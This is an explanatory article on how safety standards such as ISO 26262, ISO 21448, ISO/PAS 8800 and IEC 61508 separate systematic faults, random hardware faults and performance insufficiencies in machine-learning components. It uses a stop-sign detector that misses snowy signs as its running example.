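# Systematic faults and performance insufficiencies in machine-learning systems, and why safety arguments must tell them apart

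## Basic terms and a running example

A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Automated cars, driverless trains and industrial robots use such components for tasks like recognising objects in camera images, for which hand-written rules work poorly. A wrong output may come from a defect, such as a bug in the surrounding code or a broken chip. It can also occur when everything ran as built but the model was not good enough for the situation. Safety engineers treat these as different problems, and an argument that the system is safe must address both.

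Suppose an automated car drives past a stop sign on a bright morning after snowfall. The camera recorded the sign, but the sign detector reported nothing. One explanation is a bug in the preprocessing, the code that prepares each image for the model. This code brightens dim images by adding 40 to every pixel, and it stores brightness as a number from 0 to 255. Fresh snow measures 230, so the sum is 270, which exceeds the limit and wraps round to 14, nearly black. The model then receives a garbled image. The other explanation is that the code has no bug and the image reached the model intact, but snow covered half of the sign, and no image in the training data showed a sign in that state.

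The two cases look the same from outside the car and occur in the same weather, but they need different fixes. Neither correcting the arithmetic nor retraining the model on snowy signs would solve both problems.

### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for the preprocessing bug comes from dependability engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes three words that ordinary speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", so identifying one requires someone to make a judgement.

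Here the fault is a missing range check. On a dull day it is dormant, because no pixel comes near 255. A bright frame activates it and produces an error, the false pixel values in memory. The preprocessing fails when it passes this image on, and that failure is an external fault for the model downstream. The chain then repeats one level up, where the model misses the stop sign, the driving software has no sign to act on, and the car does not brake.

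Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never cause a failure, because redundancy catches them or because nothing uses the affected part of the state. A check that rejects very dark frames might keep this error from causing a failure if it ran after the brightening step.

A systematic fault is a defect in design, code, tools or process that produces the same wrong result whenever its conditions recur. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a *systematic failure* in a 2014 entry as one that is deterministically tied to its cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large software depend on rare and intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. A systematic fault can therefore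 be hard to reproduce and may look random for a long time.

A random hardware fault is a physical fault, such as a memory cell wearing out or radiation flipping a bit in the memory that holds the model. Nobody can say when a given chip will fail, but engineers can estimate the failure rate for chips of that type and use it to describe the risk.

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers both systematic faults and random hardware faults. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts that standard to road vehicles and is better known as ISO 26262. Both standards use integrity levels to match the rigour of development to the risk. These levels are called SILs in IEC 61508 and ASILs in ISO 26262.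 ASILs run from A to D, with D the most stringent.

### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

None of these terms fits the model that misses a snowy sign while the code and the chips work. ISO wrote a separate standard for that case, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Conrad and Schildbach (2024) explain in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* that functional safety concerns malfunctions, while SOTIF concerns the safety of the function even when every element works as intended.

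The weakness itself is a functional insufficiency, which can cause harm with no fault present. In ISO 21448, ISO (2022) divides the term in two:

- A specification insufficiency is a requirement that is missing, incomplete or wrong for a situation the system will meet. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so that the system cannot process it.
- A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's limited range. A model that misses stop signs in low sun, although its requirements cover low sun, has one.

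An insufficiency does harm only under a triggering condition, which is a circumstance in operation that turns the insufficiency into a wrong output or hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The performance insufficiency is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene caused the mistake. In the low-sun example, the triggering condition is the sun's position.

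This resembles a dormant fault and the input that activates it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) builds on the resemblance. In Burton's account, limits in the training data or the machine-learning model's architecture cause insufficiencies, certain inputs uncover them, and the model gives an erroneous output. That output becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing, such as a plausibility check, does not compensate for it.

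The root cause is the earliest cause whose correction would prevent the error, and it often arises well before the model is built. For the snowy sign, it may be a gap in the training data or, earlier still, the absence of any requirement to collect the missing data.

### Data, weights, code and platform

The detector is a supervised model, meaning its developers train it on examples labelled with the right answer. Each example is a road image, and its label gives the type of every sign and a box around it. A training program runs the images through the model, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights, test the model on images they held back from training, and install it in the car. There it processes new camera frames with the same weights until somebody installs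 an update.

No one in this process writes down what a stop sign looks like in every light, at every angle and in every state of repair. Burton considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every possible input in all but trivial applications. Instead, the labelled training images are, in effect, the detailed description of the task. Where they contain nothing relevant, the model's behaviour depends on how it happened to learn to generalise. Developers can still write requirements as limits on behaviour, stating which objects count, at what distance, and how often the model may be wrong.

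Three things that people loosely call "the model" need separate names, because they go wrong in different ways.

- **The trained weights** are numbers. They can be inadequate without containing anything that a programmer would recognise as a bug.
- **The training code** produced the weights, and it can contain ordinary bugs. A script that attaches labels to the wrong images is a systematic fault, even though its effect shows up only later, as a weak model.
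- **The execution platform** is the hardware and software that runs the weights in the car. A memory chip can break there, and a software library can miscalculate.

Burton considers established software safety methods suitable for the training and execution platforms, but poorly suited to preventing or detecting performance limits within the trained model. A reviewer can find the missing check by reading the brightening code, but will not find the model's weakness on snowy signs by reading its several million weights.

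### The stop-sign detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) illustrates these terms with a traffic-sign detector for an automated vehicle on UK roads. BSI, the British national standards body, published it in January 2025. The detector has three stages. Preprocessing normalises light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image, and it may reject an unusable frame. The second stage draws a box around each object, and the third labels the contents of each box. The results go to a database of tracked objects, which the vehicle's decision software uses.

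Hawkins derives the detector's requirements from those of the whole vehicle. The safety analysis starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs expected over that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the detector need not detect the sign in every frame. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how early the detector must detect the sign.

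| Requirement | Content | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SR1, missed signs | Correct detection, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 metres | The car must have room to stop |
| SR2, false detections | Where no stop sign exists, the component shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame" | Needless braking invites rear-end collisions |
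| SR3, position | Detection within 1.2 metres of the sign's true position | A misplaced sign may seem to apply to the wrong road |

SR2 is ambiguous. It may mean that the detector must report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one, or that it must never report an absent sign with more than 99% confidence. Two teams could build different detectors from SR2 and each believe they had complied. Such ambiguity is one way a specification insufficiency can arise.

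For testing, Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which reflects how many real signs the model detects, how many of its detections are real signs, and how well its boxes fit. The score must be at least 0.90 across a simplified list of conditions: rain and fog at four levels each, four settings for glare, three for ambient light, three for obscuration and three for damage to the sign.

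That list permits 1,728 combinations. The data came from German roads and included about 52,000 images covering 43 classes of sign, before the team removed signs that UK roads do not have. Covering every combination for all 43 classes would take about 74,000 images, even with only one image for each. Not every combination is viable, and Hawkins adds synthetic rain, fog and glare, but the real images alone could not have covered every combination on the list.

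The list does not include snow, so it does not explicitly require anyone to collect pictures of snowy signs, although snow on a sign could count as obscuration, which the list includes at 10% and 50%. If the detector misses a snowy sign, it has a performance insufficiency, because it cannot recognise the sign, and an underlying specification insufficiency, because no requirement mentioned snow. The two often occur together.

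Burton gives a general form for such requirements, a kind of contract. Let M be the system, A the assumptions about an input and G the guarantee on the output. Ideally, for every input i:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Whenever the assumptions hold, the output satisfies the guarantee. The inputs that the model is specified to handle make up its input space. For the detector, Hawkins defines it both by road conditions and by technical properties such as image resolution. Nobody can prove the contract for every input in so large a space, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

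P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

Here AC is the acceptance criterion, which is generally the level of residual risk that the system must be shown to stay within, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres. For a single frame, the 95% in SR1 serves as the criterion. The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs on real roads, which nobody knows exactly, so any measured rate is an approximation.

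The formula leaves two gaps that matter for the snowy sign. If A lists rain, fog and glare but not snow, a snowy sign falls outside the assumptions, and the detector can satisfy its contract even if the car drives through the junction. If A does include snow, an average can hide the detector's failures on snowy signs. Suppose one sign in a hundred is snowy and the detector misses it in every frame, but finds the other signs in 97% of frames. Its overall rate is about 96%, which satisfies SR1. Many frames don't give many independent chances to detect the sign either, because snow stays on it from one frame to the next. If misses were independent, at the overall miss rate of about 4%, ten in a row would have a probability of about one in a hundred trillion.

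### What a safety argument is

A safety argument, also called an assurance argument, is a structured case that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation, defines the notation in its *GSN Community Standard* (2021). This section uses only four of the notation's elements.

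A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector meets SR1 on UK roads". A strategy is the reasoning that divides a claim into smaller ones, for example by taking each weather condition in turn. Evidence, such as a report of tests on images the developers never used, supports the lowest-level claims. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support.

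Hawkins deals with functional insufficiencies of the machine-learning component and assumes that other work addresses random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform. This division is reasonable provided that the other work has been done. The brightening bug is an example of a fault that both sides could miss. Preprocessing is part of the detector in Hawkins's design, but its code is conventional software, so a team that studies only the model and the platform team could easily each assume that the other had checked it.

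### What depends on the classification

The rules that apply depend on whether the missed sign is classed as a fault or an insufficiency. Hawkins applies ISO's specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for its functional insufficiencies. The vocabulary is still changing. In October 2026 ISO registered a project for a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, whose first part will cover definitions and concepts.

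What counts as evidence also depends on the classification. A single test with a pixel value of 230 exposes the brightening bug, and a code review can show that the correction is right. For random hardware faults, the evidence includes failure rates. No single image can show that the model is good enough, so its developers need to measure its error rate on images that represent the roads where the car will drive. Burton notes that a lower target rate requires a more precise estimate.

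The three problems also need different remedies. A second, identical computer protects against a broken chip but runs the same faulty brightening code and the same weights. Developers have to correct the code to fix the bug. For the snowy sign, they need new training data and a requirement that mentions snow, or a rule that keeps the car from driving itself when snow may cover the signs.

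## How safety standards divide the causes of failure

Three ISO documents divide up the possible causes of a car missing a stop sign. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to the vehicle's AI components. Most other industries start from IEC 61508, which covers random hardware failures and systematic failures but has no separate category for a system that works as built and still isn't good enough.

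To find the right document, an engineer needs to know both the kind of cause and the part in which it arose. The brightening bug and the weakness on snowy signs fall under different documents, even though they are in the same detector, one processing stage apart.

### ISO 26262: malfunctions

A vehicle malfunctions when it departs from what its designers intended. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, the ISO 26262 series treats the intended function as safe and covers faults that make the system deviate from it. This leaves open whether a car could be dangerous even when it does exactly what its designers intended.

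Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) describe the process in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. In Part 3 of the standard, the team identifies hazards, such as entering a junction without stopping, rates the risk of each, and sets a safety goal for it. The goal and every requirement derived from it take the hazard's ASIL. If the risk is low enough, the hazard is labelled QM, which means that ordinary quality management is sufficient.

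Part 6 then covers software development. Engineers specify the software, design its architecture and write its units, the smallest pieces that can be tested separately. They then test in the opposite order, checking each level against its specification. Engineers call this the V model because specification runs down one side of the V and testing runs up the other.

This works well for the brightening code. Its specification might require every output pixel to be the input plus 40, capped at 255. In boundary value analysis, one of the techniques in Part 6, the tester checks the values where behaviour should change. An input of 215 correctly gives 255, but an input of 216 gives 256, which wraps round to 0, and the test fails.

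The detector that misses snowy signs can pass the same process. All of its code may meet its specification, and no software unit test would reveal that the training images lacked snow.

### ISO 21448: insufficiencies without a fault

ISO published a provisional specification on the safety of the intended functionality in 2019 and replaced it with ISO 21448 in June 2022. The 2022 edition covers all levels of driving automation and adds a clause on monitoring vehicles after sale. It applies where safety depends on correctly interpreting the vehicle's surroundings with complex sensors and algorithms. ISO does not intend it for established functions with trusted test methods, such as airbags and stability control.

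ISO places functional insufficiencies at two levels. At the vehicle level, the specification of the function may be inadequate. At the level of an element, such as a camera or a detector, either the specification or the performance may be inadequate. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in an element, the result is an output insufficiency, such as the detector's failure to report the snow-covered sign.

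An output insufficiency may or may not endanger anyone, depending on the rest of the system. If the car relies on the detector alone, one missed stop sign can lead directly to hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls the weakness a single-point functional insufficiency. If the car also has a map of stop signs, it drives through the junction only when the map is missing that sign too, so the same detector, with the same weights, has a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

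The clauses of the standard follow the order of the work:

| Clauses | Activity | Applied to snow on signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 6 | Specify the function, identify hazards and set acceptance criteria | State where and when the car may drive itself |
| 7 | Look for potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Ask what could hide a sign, and list snow |
| 8 | Modify the function | Improve the detector or restrict its use in snow |
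| 9 and 10 | Plan the testing and evaluate known scenarios | Test with snowy signs |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Drive widely enough to meet conditions nobody listed |
| 12 and 13 | Decide on release and monitor the vehicles in use | Collect reports of missed signs in winter |

If the analyst thinks of snow during the clause 7 analysis, it becomes a known scenario that the team can test on purpose. Otherwise, the team has to rely on encountering snow by chance during the clause 11 test drives, or on reports from customers' cars.

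ISO 21448 excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, cybersecurity threats (covered by ISO/SAE 21434), and direct harm from a technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor. However, the overview of causes in its introduction assigns foreseeable misuse and effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including weather and electromagnetic interference, to both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. In one of ISO's examples of misuse, a driver switches on a function meant for highways while in a town, and the vehicle does not react to a stop sign. No component is broken and the detector may never have had a requirement to find stop signs, so the driver's action is the triggering condition.

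ISO concedes that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because the measures against them differ.

### Where ISO 26262 did not fit machine learning

Before any version of ISO 21448 existed, Salay and colleagues reviewed all ten parts of the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, for places where the standard addresses software and a machine-learning component would need different treatment. They found five problem areas, all in Parts 3 and 6.

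ISO 26262 defined a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. But harm can also occur without any malfunction, because drivers who overestimate an assistance system may stop watching the road, and their skills may fade.

Faults were a smaller problem. Salay and colleagues identified some that only machine learning has, in the structure of the network, the learning algorithm or the training set. Others only appear to be new, such as a random change to a connection in a running network, which comes from an ordinary fault in the software or hardware that runs it. Salay and colleagues also saw nothing new in how machine-learning components fail, because most software fails by giving a wrong output for some input.

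Training sets conflicted more deeply with the standard. The V model requires a complete specification at each level, but a training set replaces part of the specification and is always incomplete. It may be impossible to close this gap, although partial rules are possible, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. For functions that depend on perception, Salay and colleagues recommended relaxing the requirement for a complete specification and instead requiring partial specifications and measures of data coverage.

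Using one network for the whole task, from camera image to steering command, also conflicts with ISO 26262. Under the standard, a system should have a stable hierarchy of components that people can examine separately. Any such structure inside a network emerges from training and may change when developers retrain it on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging single-network designs.

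Finally, they sorted the software techniques in Part 6. The standard lists 75, including 34 for single units. Some of the 34 need no change, because they treat the unit as a closed box or carry over easily. For example, a tester can inject faults into a network by breaking links or altering weights. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together. About 40% of the 34 do not apply at all, including the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

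The 40% figure counts techniques and does not measure how much safety each provides, so a naming rule counts as much as fault injection. The distribution across integrity levels is more worrying, because most of the techniques that the standard highly recommends and that carry over unchanged apply at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

### ISO/PAS 8800: both kinds of cause in AI elements

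On 13 December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. ISO says the document covers undesired safety-related vehicle behaviour that has three causes in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

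ISO/PAS 8800 therefore covers all three kinds of cause in one document. Its scope is wider than that of ISO 21448, because it includes AI that does not interpret the vehicle's surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance, which falls outside ISO 21448.

ISO sets out principles for building an assurance argument for each project, but does not prescribe what a developer must do to reach an acceptable risk. It considers detailed requirements impossible while applications vary so widely and methods change so quickly.

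#### Which parts still belong to ISO 26262

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, studied how an independent assessor could apply the documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows where the boundary lies inside a system. In ISO/PAS 8800, an AI system contains one or more AI components. A component may be an AI model, such as a trained network, or a step that processes data before or after the model.

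ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the AI models. ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function, the elements without AI and the components that are not models. Skoglund and colleagues give the example of preprocessing that does not use AI, which an assessor judges under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system.

Under that rule, ISO 26262 covers the brightening code, which must meet the requirements of Part 6 in full, including boundary tests. The standard also remains the starting point for broken chips and for ordinary bugs in the software that runs the network. The rule doesn't specify which team does the work, so a project plan still has to name one.

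Skoglund and colleagues worked through the case of a network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. A large enough error can cause overcharging and, in the extreme case, a runaway rise in temperature. The system has no camera or radar, so they needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. A road-sign detector also needs ISO 21448.

In one design, a simple monitor without AI reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. Measures against the typical sensor failure modes in ISO 26262, such as a signal that sticks at a plausible value, are divided between the monitor and the network. Conventional methods suffice for the monitor's share, but the network's share needs the process in ISO/PAS 8800. The monitor takes over the whole safety requirement only if it can intervene in every way that the network may fail. Otherwise, some of the requirement stays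 with the network.

#### How clause 6.7 traces an error to its cause

Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out the model of causes that much of the document is based on. Its three subclauses cover a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety.

UL, a company that tests and certifies products, illustrates the chain with an animal on the road. The specification of the training data omits that kind of animal, so the dataset contains no pictures of it. When such an animal appears in front of a car, perhaps years later, its presence is the triggering condition. The model overlooks or misclassifies the animal, and the car may hit it.

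According to Skoglund and colleagues, the root cause of an AI error may lie in the safety requirements, the datasets or the design of the model. The error with the snowy sign could have come from any of them.

- **Requirements:** nobody wrote that the detector must find signs under snow.
- **Data:** the requirement mentions snow, but the images that the team collected show hardly any.
- **Design:** the team collected plenty of snowy images, but reduces them to such a low resolution that the visible half of a distant sign covers only a few pixels.

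The root cause determines what the team has to change. Adding snowy images would help in the second case but not in the third, where they would reach the model in the same degraded form.

Classifying errors by safety impact is useful because errors with the same cause can have very different consequences. If the detector misses a stop sign in one frame and finds it in the next nineteen, the car stops normally. If it misses the sign in all twenty, the car may not stop. If the sign is on a side road that the car will not take, missing it in every frame may have no effect.

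#### Hazards and the role of ISO/TS 5083

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or under a more specific document such as ISO/TS 5083. The danger of a missed sign cannot be assessed from the detector alone, because it depends on the vehicle's speed, its brakes and the traffic at the junction.

ISO/TS 5083, which was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, covers automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. The stop-sign detector's safety requirements come from the vehicle level, and the team follows ISO/PAS 8800 to refine and meet them. If the detector cannot meet them, the team has to change the vehicle's design or its permitted operating conditions.

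#### What became of the problems from 2017

Both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 contain provisions that bear on the five problem areas of Salay and colleagues.

| Problem in ISO 26262 | Later provision |
| --- | --- |
| A hazard required a malfunction | ISO 21448 takes over the definition and replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous"; it also covers drivers who trust the system too much |
| No treatment of faults specific to machine learning | ISO/PAS 8800 has a model of AI errors and their causes (clause 6.7) and an AI safety life cycle (clause 7) |
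| Training sets are incomplete specifications | Clause 9 refines the requirements and defines the input space; clause 11 covers datasets from their requirements to their maintenance |
| Networks have no stable components | Annex F discusses how to identify software units within a neural network |
| Many software techniques do not apply | Annex C analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning |

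In a draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO divided Annex C between Part 4 of ISO 26262, on system development, and Part 6, on software. ISO marks all the annexes as informative, meaning advisory, so a company can claim conformity without following Annex C or Annex F. ISO also states in the introduction that the document is not restricted to specific AI methods, whereas Salay and colleagues wanted to limit machine learning to single components.

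#### The successor to ISO/PAS 8800

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It abandoned an early plan for a two-part PAS and is now preparing a series of full standards. The series begins with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the vocabulary project of October 2026. ISO plans for Part 2 to cover general requirements and a safety life cycle, and for later parts to cover particular methods such as machine learning.

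The scope of the new series mentions only "AI errors", whereas ISO/PAS 8800 lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The new series may still include these three categories in its definitions, but a team writing a safety argument now should state which edition its terms come from.

Two supporting reports are also in preparation, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. DIN, the German standards institute, lists June 2026 as the start date for both.

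### IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in general, including those in chemical plants and machine tools. It distinguishes the equipment under control, such as an industrial robot, from the safety functions that keep it in a safe state. A sensor that stops the robot when somebody enters its cell performs a safety function.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is the guidance on AI that accompanies this standard. According to ISO/IEC, the established functional safety standards did not cover AI at the time, and some prohibited it.

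ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides causes differently from the car standards. It notes that data shapes an AI function more than a specification does, and concludes that the list of measures against systematic failures needs extending. It mentions ISO 21448 as a standard that covers performance limits, but creates no such category itself. The detector's weakness on snowy signs would therefore count as an insufficiency in a car, while the engineers of a warehouse robot would handle the same weakness with the extended measures against systematic failures.

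A similar distinction does appear within the report. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of TR 5469, separates two kinds of malicious input. One kind breaks the software, for instance through an integer overflow, which is the same type of error as the brightening bug. The other causes the model to produce a wrong output while the software works properly. Conventional security standards address the first kind, but following them is not enough to protect a model against the second.

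The report also separates a model's structure from its parameters, such as trained weights. Most of the model's knowledge of the task is in the parameters. Without them, the structure resembles a software library, so IEC 61508 often suffices for it. If engineers set the parameters by hand in a simple formula, the existing standards still apply, but the parameters of a large neural network may be too complex to understand or verify.

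#### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 gives an example of a two-axis classification scheme for determining how far the existing standards apply. One axis, the usage level, describes what the AI does in the system.

| Usage level | Use of AI | Example from a car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where the AI function can make automated decisions | The stop-sign detector |
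| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that only diagnoses camera faults |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An offline tool that helps to develop the braking logic |
| B2 | Only during development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | An offline tool that helps to develop a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A speed adviser that makes emergency braking rarer |
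| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A voice assistant on an isolated computer |

The technology class describes how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties that safety requires.

- **Class I:** they can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can provide the missing evidence.
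- **Class III:** the existing standards are not enough, and no known methods close the gap.

At every usage level except D, Class I technology can follow the existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and the report offers no solution for Class III. At level D, the existing standards suffice for any class because the separation protects the safety function.

Different parts of one component can belong to different classes. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the lower software layers of a neural network are C++ libraries. These libraries are Class I because engineers can review them under IEC 61508, while the deep-learning model above them is more likely to be Class II or III.

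In the stop-sign detector, the brightening code and software libraries are Class I. The trained network is Class II if the team can find methods that show it meets its requirements, and Class III otherwise. The class therefore depends partly on the state of research, because better verification methods could move a network from Class III to Class II without any change to the network. It also depends on the task, since a required error rate of one in a thousand is much easier to demonstrate than one in a billion.

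The scheme classifies technologies by how well people can assure them, not by what causes them to fail. A Class II network can fail because of a mislabelled dataset, a gap in the data or a damaged memory chip, so an engineer still needs the categories of fault and insufficiency to decide what to investigate. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 mentions the classes and usage levels, but the document does not build on them.

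#### An objection from adaptive control

Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469 describes only some AI systems. The paper quotes a passage in which a model contains knowledge and an algorithm uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. In this description, the model is an oracle, something that other software consults. The algorithm is ordinary software that engineers can often check using IEC 61508.

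In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with an adaptive control system that included a neural network. The network helped the pilot fly with normal control inputs even when some of the aircraft's control surfaces no longer worked. Such a network can also continue to learn during flight.

Ladkin compares the two designs block by block. In adaptive control, the model represents the vehicle and its environment, and the controller takes the place of the algorithm. The controller does not query the model, because the designers fix in advance what information the controller receives. It outputs a command to an actuator, such as the motor that moves a rudder, rather than a prediction. Ladkin considers this last difference irreconcilable.

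The learned part is now inside the controller, where the quoted passage puts software that IEC 61508 can handle. A wrong command changes the vehicle's motion at once, so any protection against harm has to sit between the controller and the actuators. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 leaves adaptive controllers without adequate guidance.

Part of this criticism concerns wording that differs from the published report. Where Ladkin quotes an algorithm and a model, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition refers to a model and its parameters, and states that safety depends on both. This description fits a trained controller better, because a trained controller has a structure and learned parameters. The published report also defines "AI model", a term Ladkin criticised the definitions for omitting.

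The objection about feedback still applies despite the change of wording. According to a note in the report, its diagram of an AI system omits the feedback loops of systems that are closely tied to decisions or that change the real world. For usage levels A to C, the classification table allows learning only during development. It therefore doesn't cover a safety-related controller that learns in flight, although the text elsewhere only advises great care with such systems.

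Ladkin's argument matters little for the stop-sign detector, because its weights stay fixed between updates and the driving software uses it as an oracle. The argument matters more for the network that turns the detector's results into braking and steering, and even more for a single network that both detects signs and controls the car.

#### Drafts that will add requirements

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts and other outsiders may still treat such a document as evidence of good practice.

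ISO/IEC is preparing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance, and Part 3 examples of application. ISO/IEC registered the projects for Parts 1 and 2 in May 2024. Part 3 has reached the committee draft stage, and the period for votes and comments closed on 11 April 2026.

According to DIN's project notice, Part 1 is meant to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing or verifying safety functions. A manufacturer of warehouse robots would therefore still need IEC 61508, or its industry's standard, for random hardware failures and ordinary bugs.

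### Aviation

Aviation standards and guidance focus on the learning process. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aircraft, set up a joint group to produce a machine-learning standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on "learning assurance", an applicant has to show that its engineers found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs and generalises well enough for its task.

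In aviation, learning assurance would cover both a script that mislabels images and a dataset with too few images of snow. The car standards would class the script as a systematic fault and the shortage of snow images as a cause of insufficiency. An engineer who moves a component from a car to an aircraft therefore cannot simply reuse the two categories, although the evidence behind them may still be useful.

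### Which document covers which part of the detector

The table shows which of these documents apply to the stop-sign detector and the equipment around it. Where it lists two documents for a car, the first is the starting point. The general-industry column shows where an engineer would look if the same component guided a warehouse robot.

| What goes wrong | Class of cause | Documents for a car | General industry |
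| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation flips a bit in the memory that holds the weights | Random hardware fault | ISO 26262, with ISO/PAS 8800 for the effect on the AI system | IEC 61508 |
| The brightening code lacks a range check | Systematic fault | ISO 26262, Part 6 | IEC 61508, Part 3 |
| A software library multiplies the weights incorrectly | Systematic fault | ISO 26262, Part 6 | IEC 61508, Part 3 (TR 5469 Class I) |
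| A script attaches labels to the wrong training images | Systematic fault in the training process | ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 11 (data) and 15 (tools) | TR 5469, clauses 9 and 11 |
| The requirements do not mention snow | Specification insufficiency | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800, clause 9 | TR 5469, clause 8 |
| The network misses snowy signs that the requirements cover | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 | TR 5469, Class II or III |
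| The camera cannot resolve a sign at 80 metres in low sun | Performance insufficiency outside the AI system | ISO 21448 | IEC 61508, with no separate category |
| The driver uses a highway function in a town with stop signs | Foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | IEC 61508, risk assessment |
| An intruder alters the weights through a security flaw | Cyberattack | ISO/SAE 21434 | IEC 62443 |

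## Whether a performance insufficiency is a kind of systematic fault

ISO separates functional insufficiencies from systematic faults because different measures work against each, although the definitions don't require the separation. Engineers working under IEC 61508 still have to classify a trained model's inadequate performance as either a systematic failure or a random hardware failure.

### Testing the definition on a frozen model

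Under the IEC 61508 definition in Electropedia, a systematic failure is tied deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design or process can eliminate. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes an almost identical definition from ISO 26262. If the stop-sign detector's requirements do cover snow, its weakness on half-covered signs is purely a performance insufficiency. That weakness then seems to meet the definition, by a three-step argument.

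1. **The failure is deterministic.** Engineers can save the frame in which the detector missed the sign and run it again. The weights are the same, so the detector misses the sign again.
2. **It has a cause.** The training data contained too few images of signs under snow.
3. **Only a change to the design or process removes it.** Restarting the computer or fitting an identical new one doesn't help. The developers have to retrain the model, redesign it, or forbid its use in snow.

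The second step is the weakest. If the developers retrained on the same images from different starting weights, the new model might detect the sign, so the gap in the data may be only part of the cause. But the definition does not require anyone to have isolated the cause.

Some authors reject the conclusion because they regard machine-learning errors as random. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes ordinary software as deterministic and AI software as predictable only statistically, and proposes giving the AI system part of the budget for random failures. The 2021 white paper likewise calls all machine-learning models stochastic. Training does involve chance, because the starting weights and image order are usually random, but this randomness ends when the developers freeze the weights.

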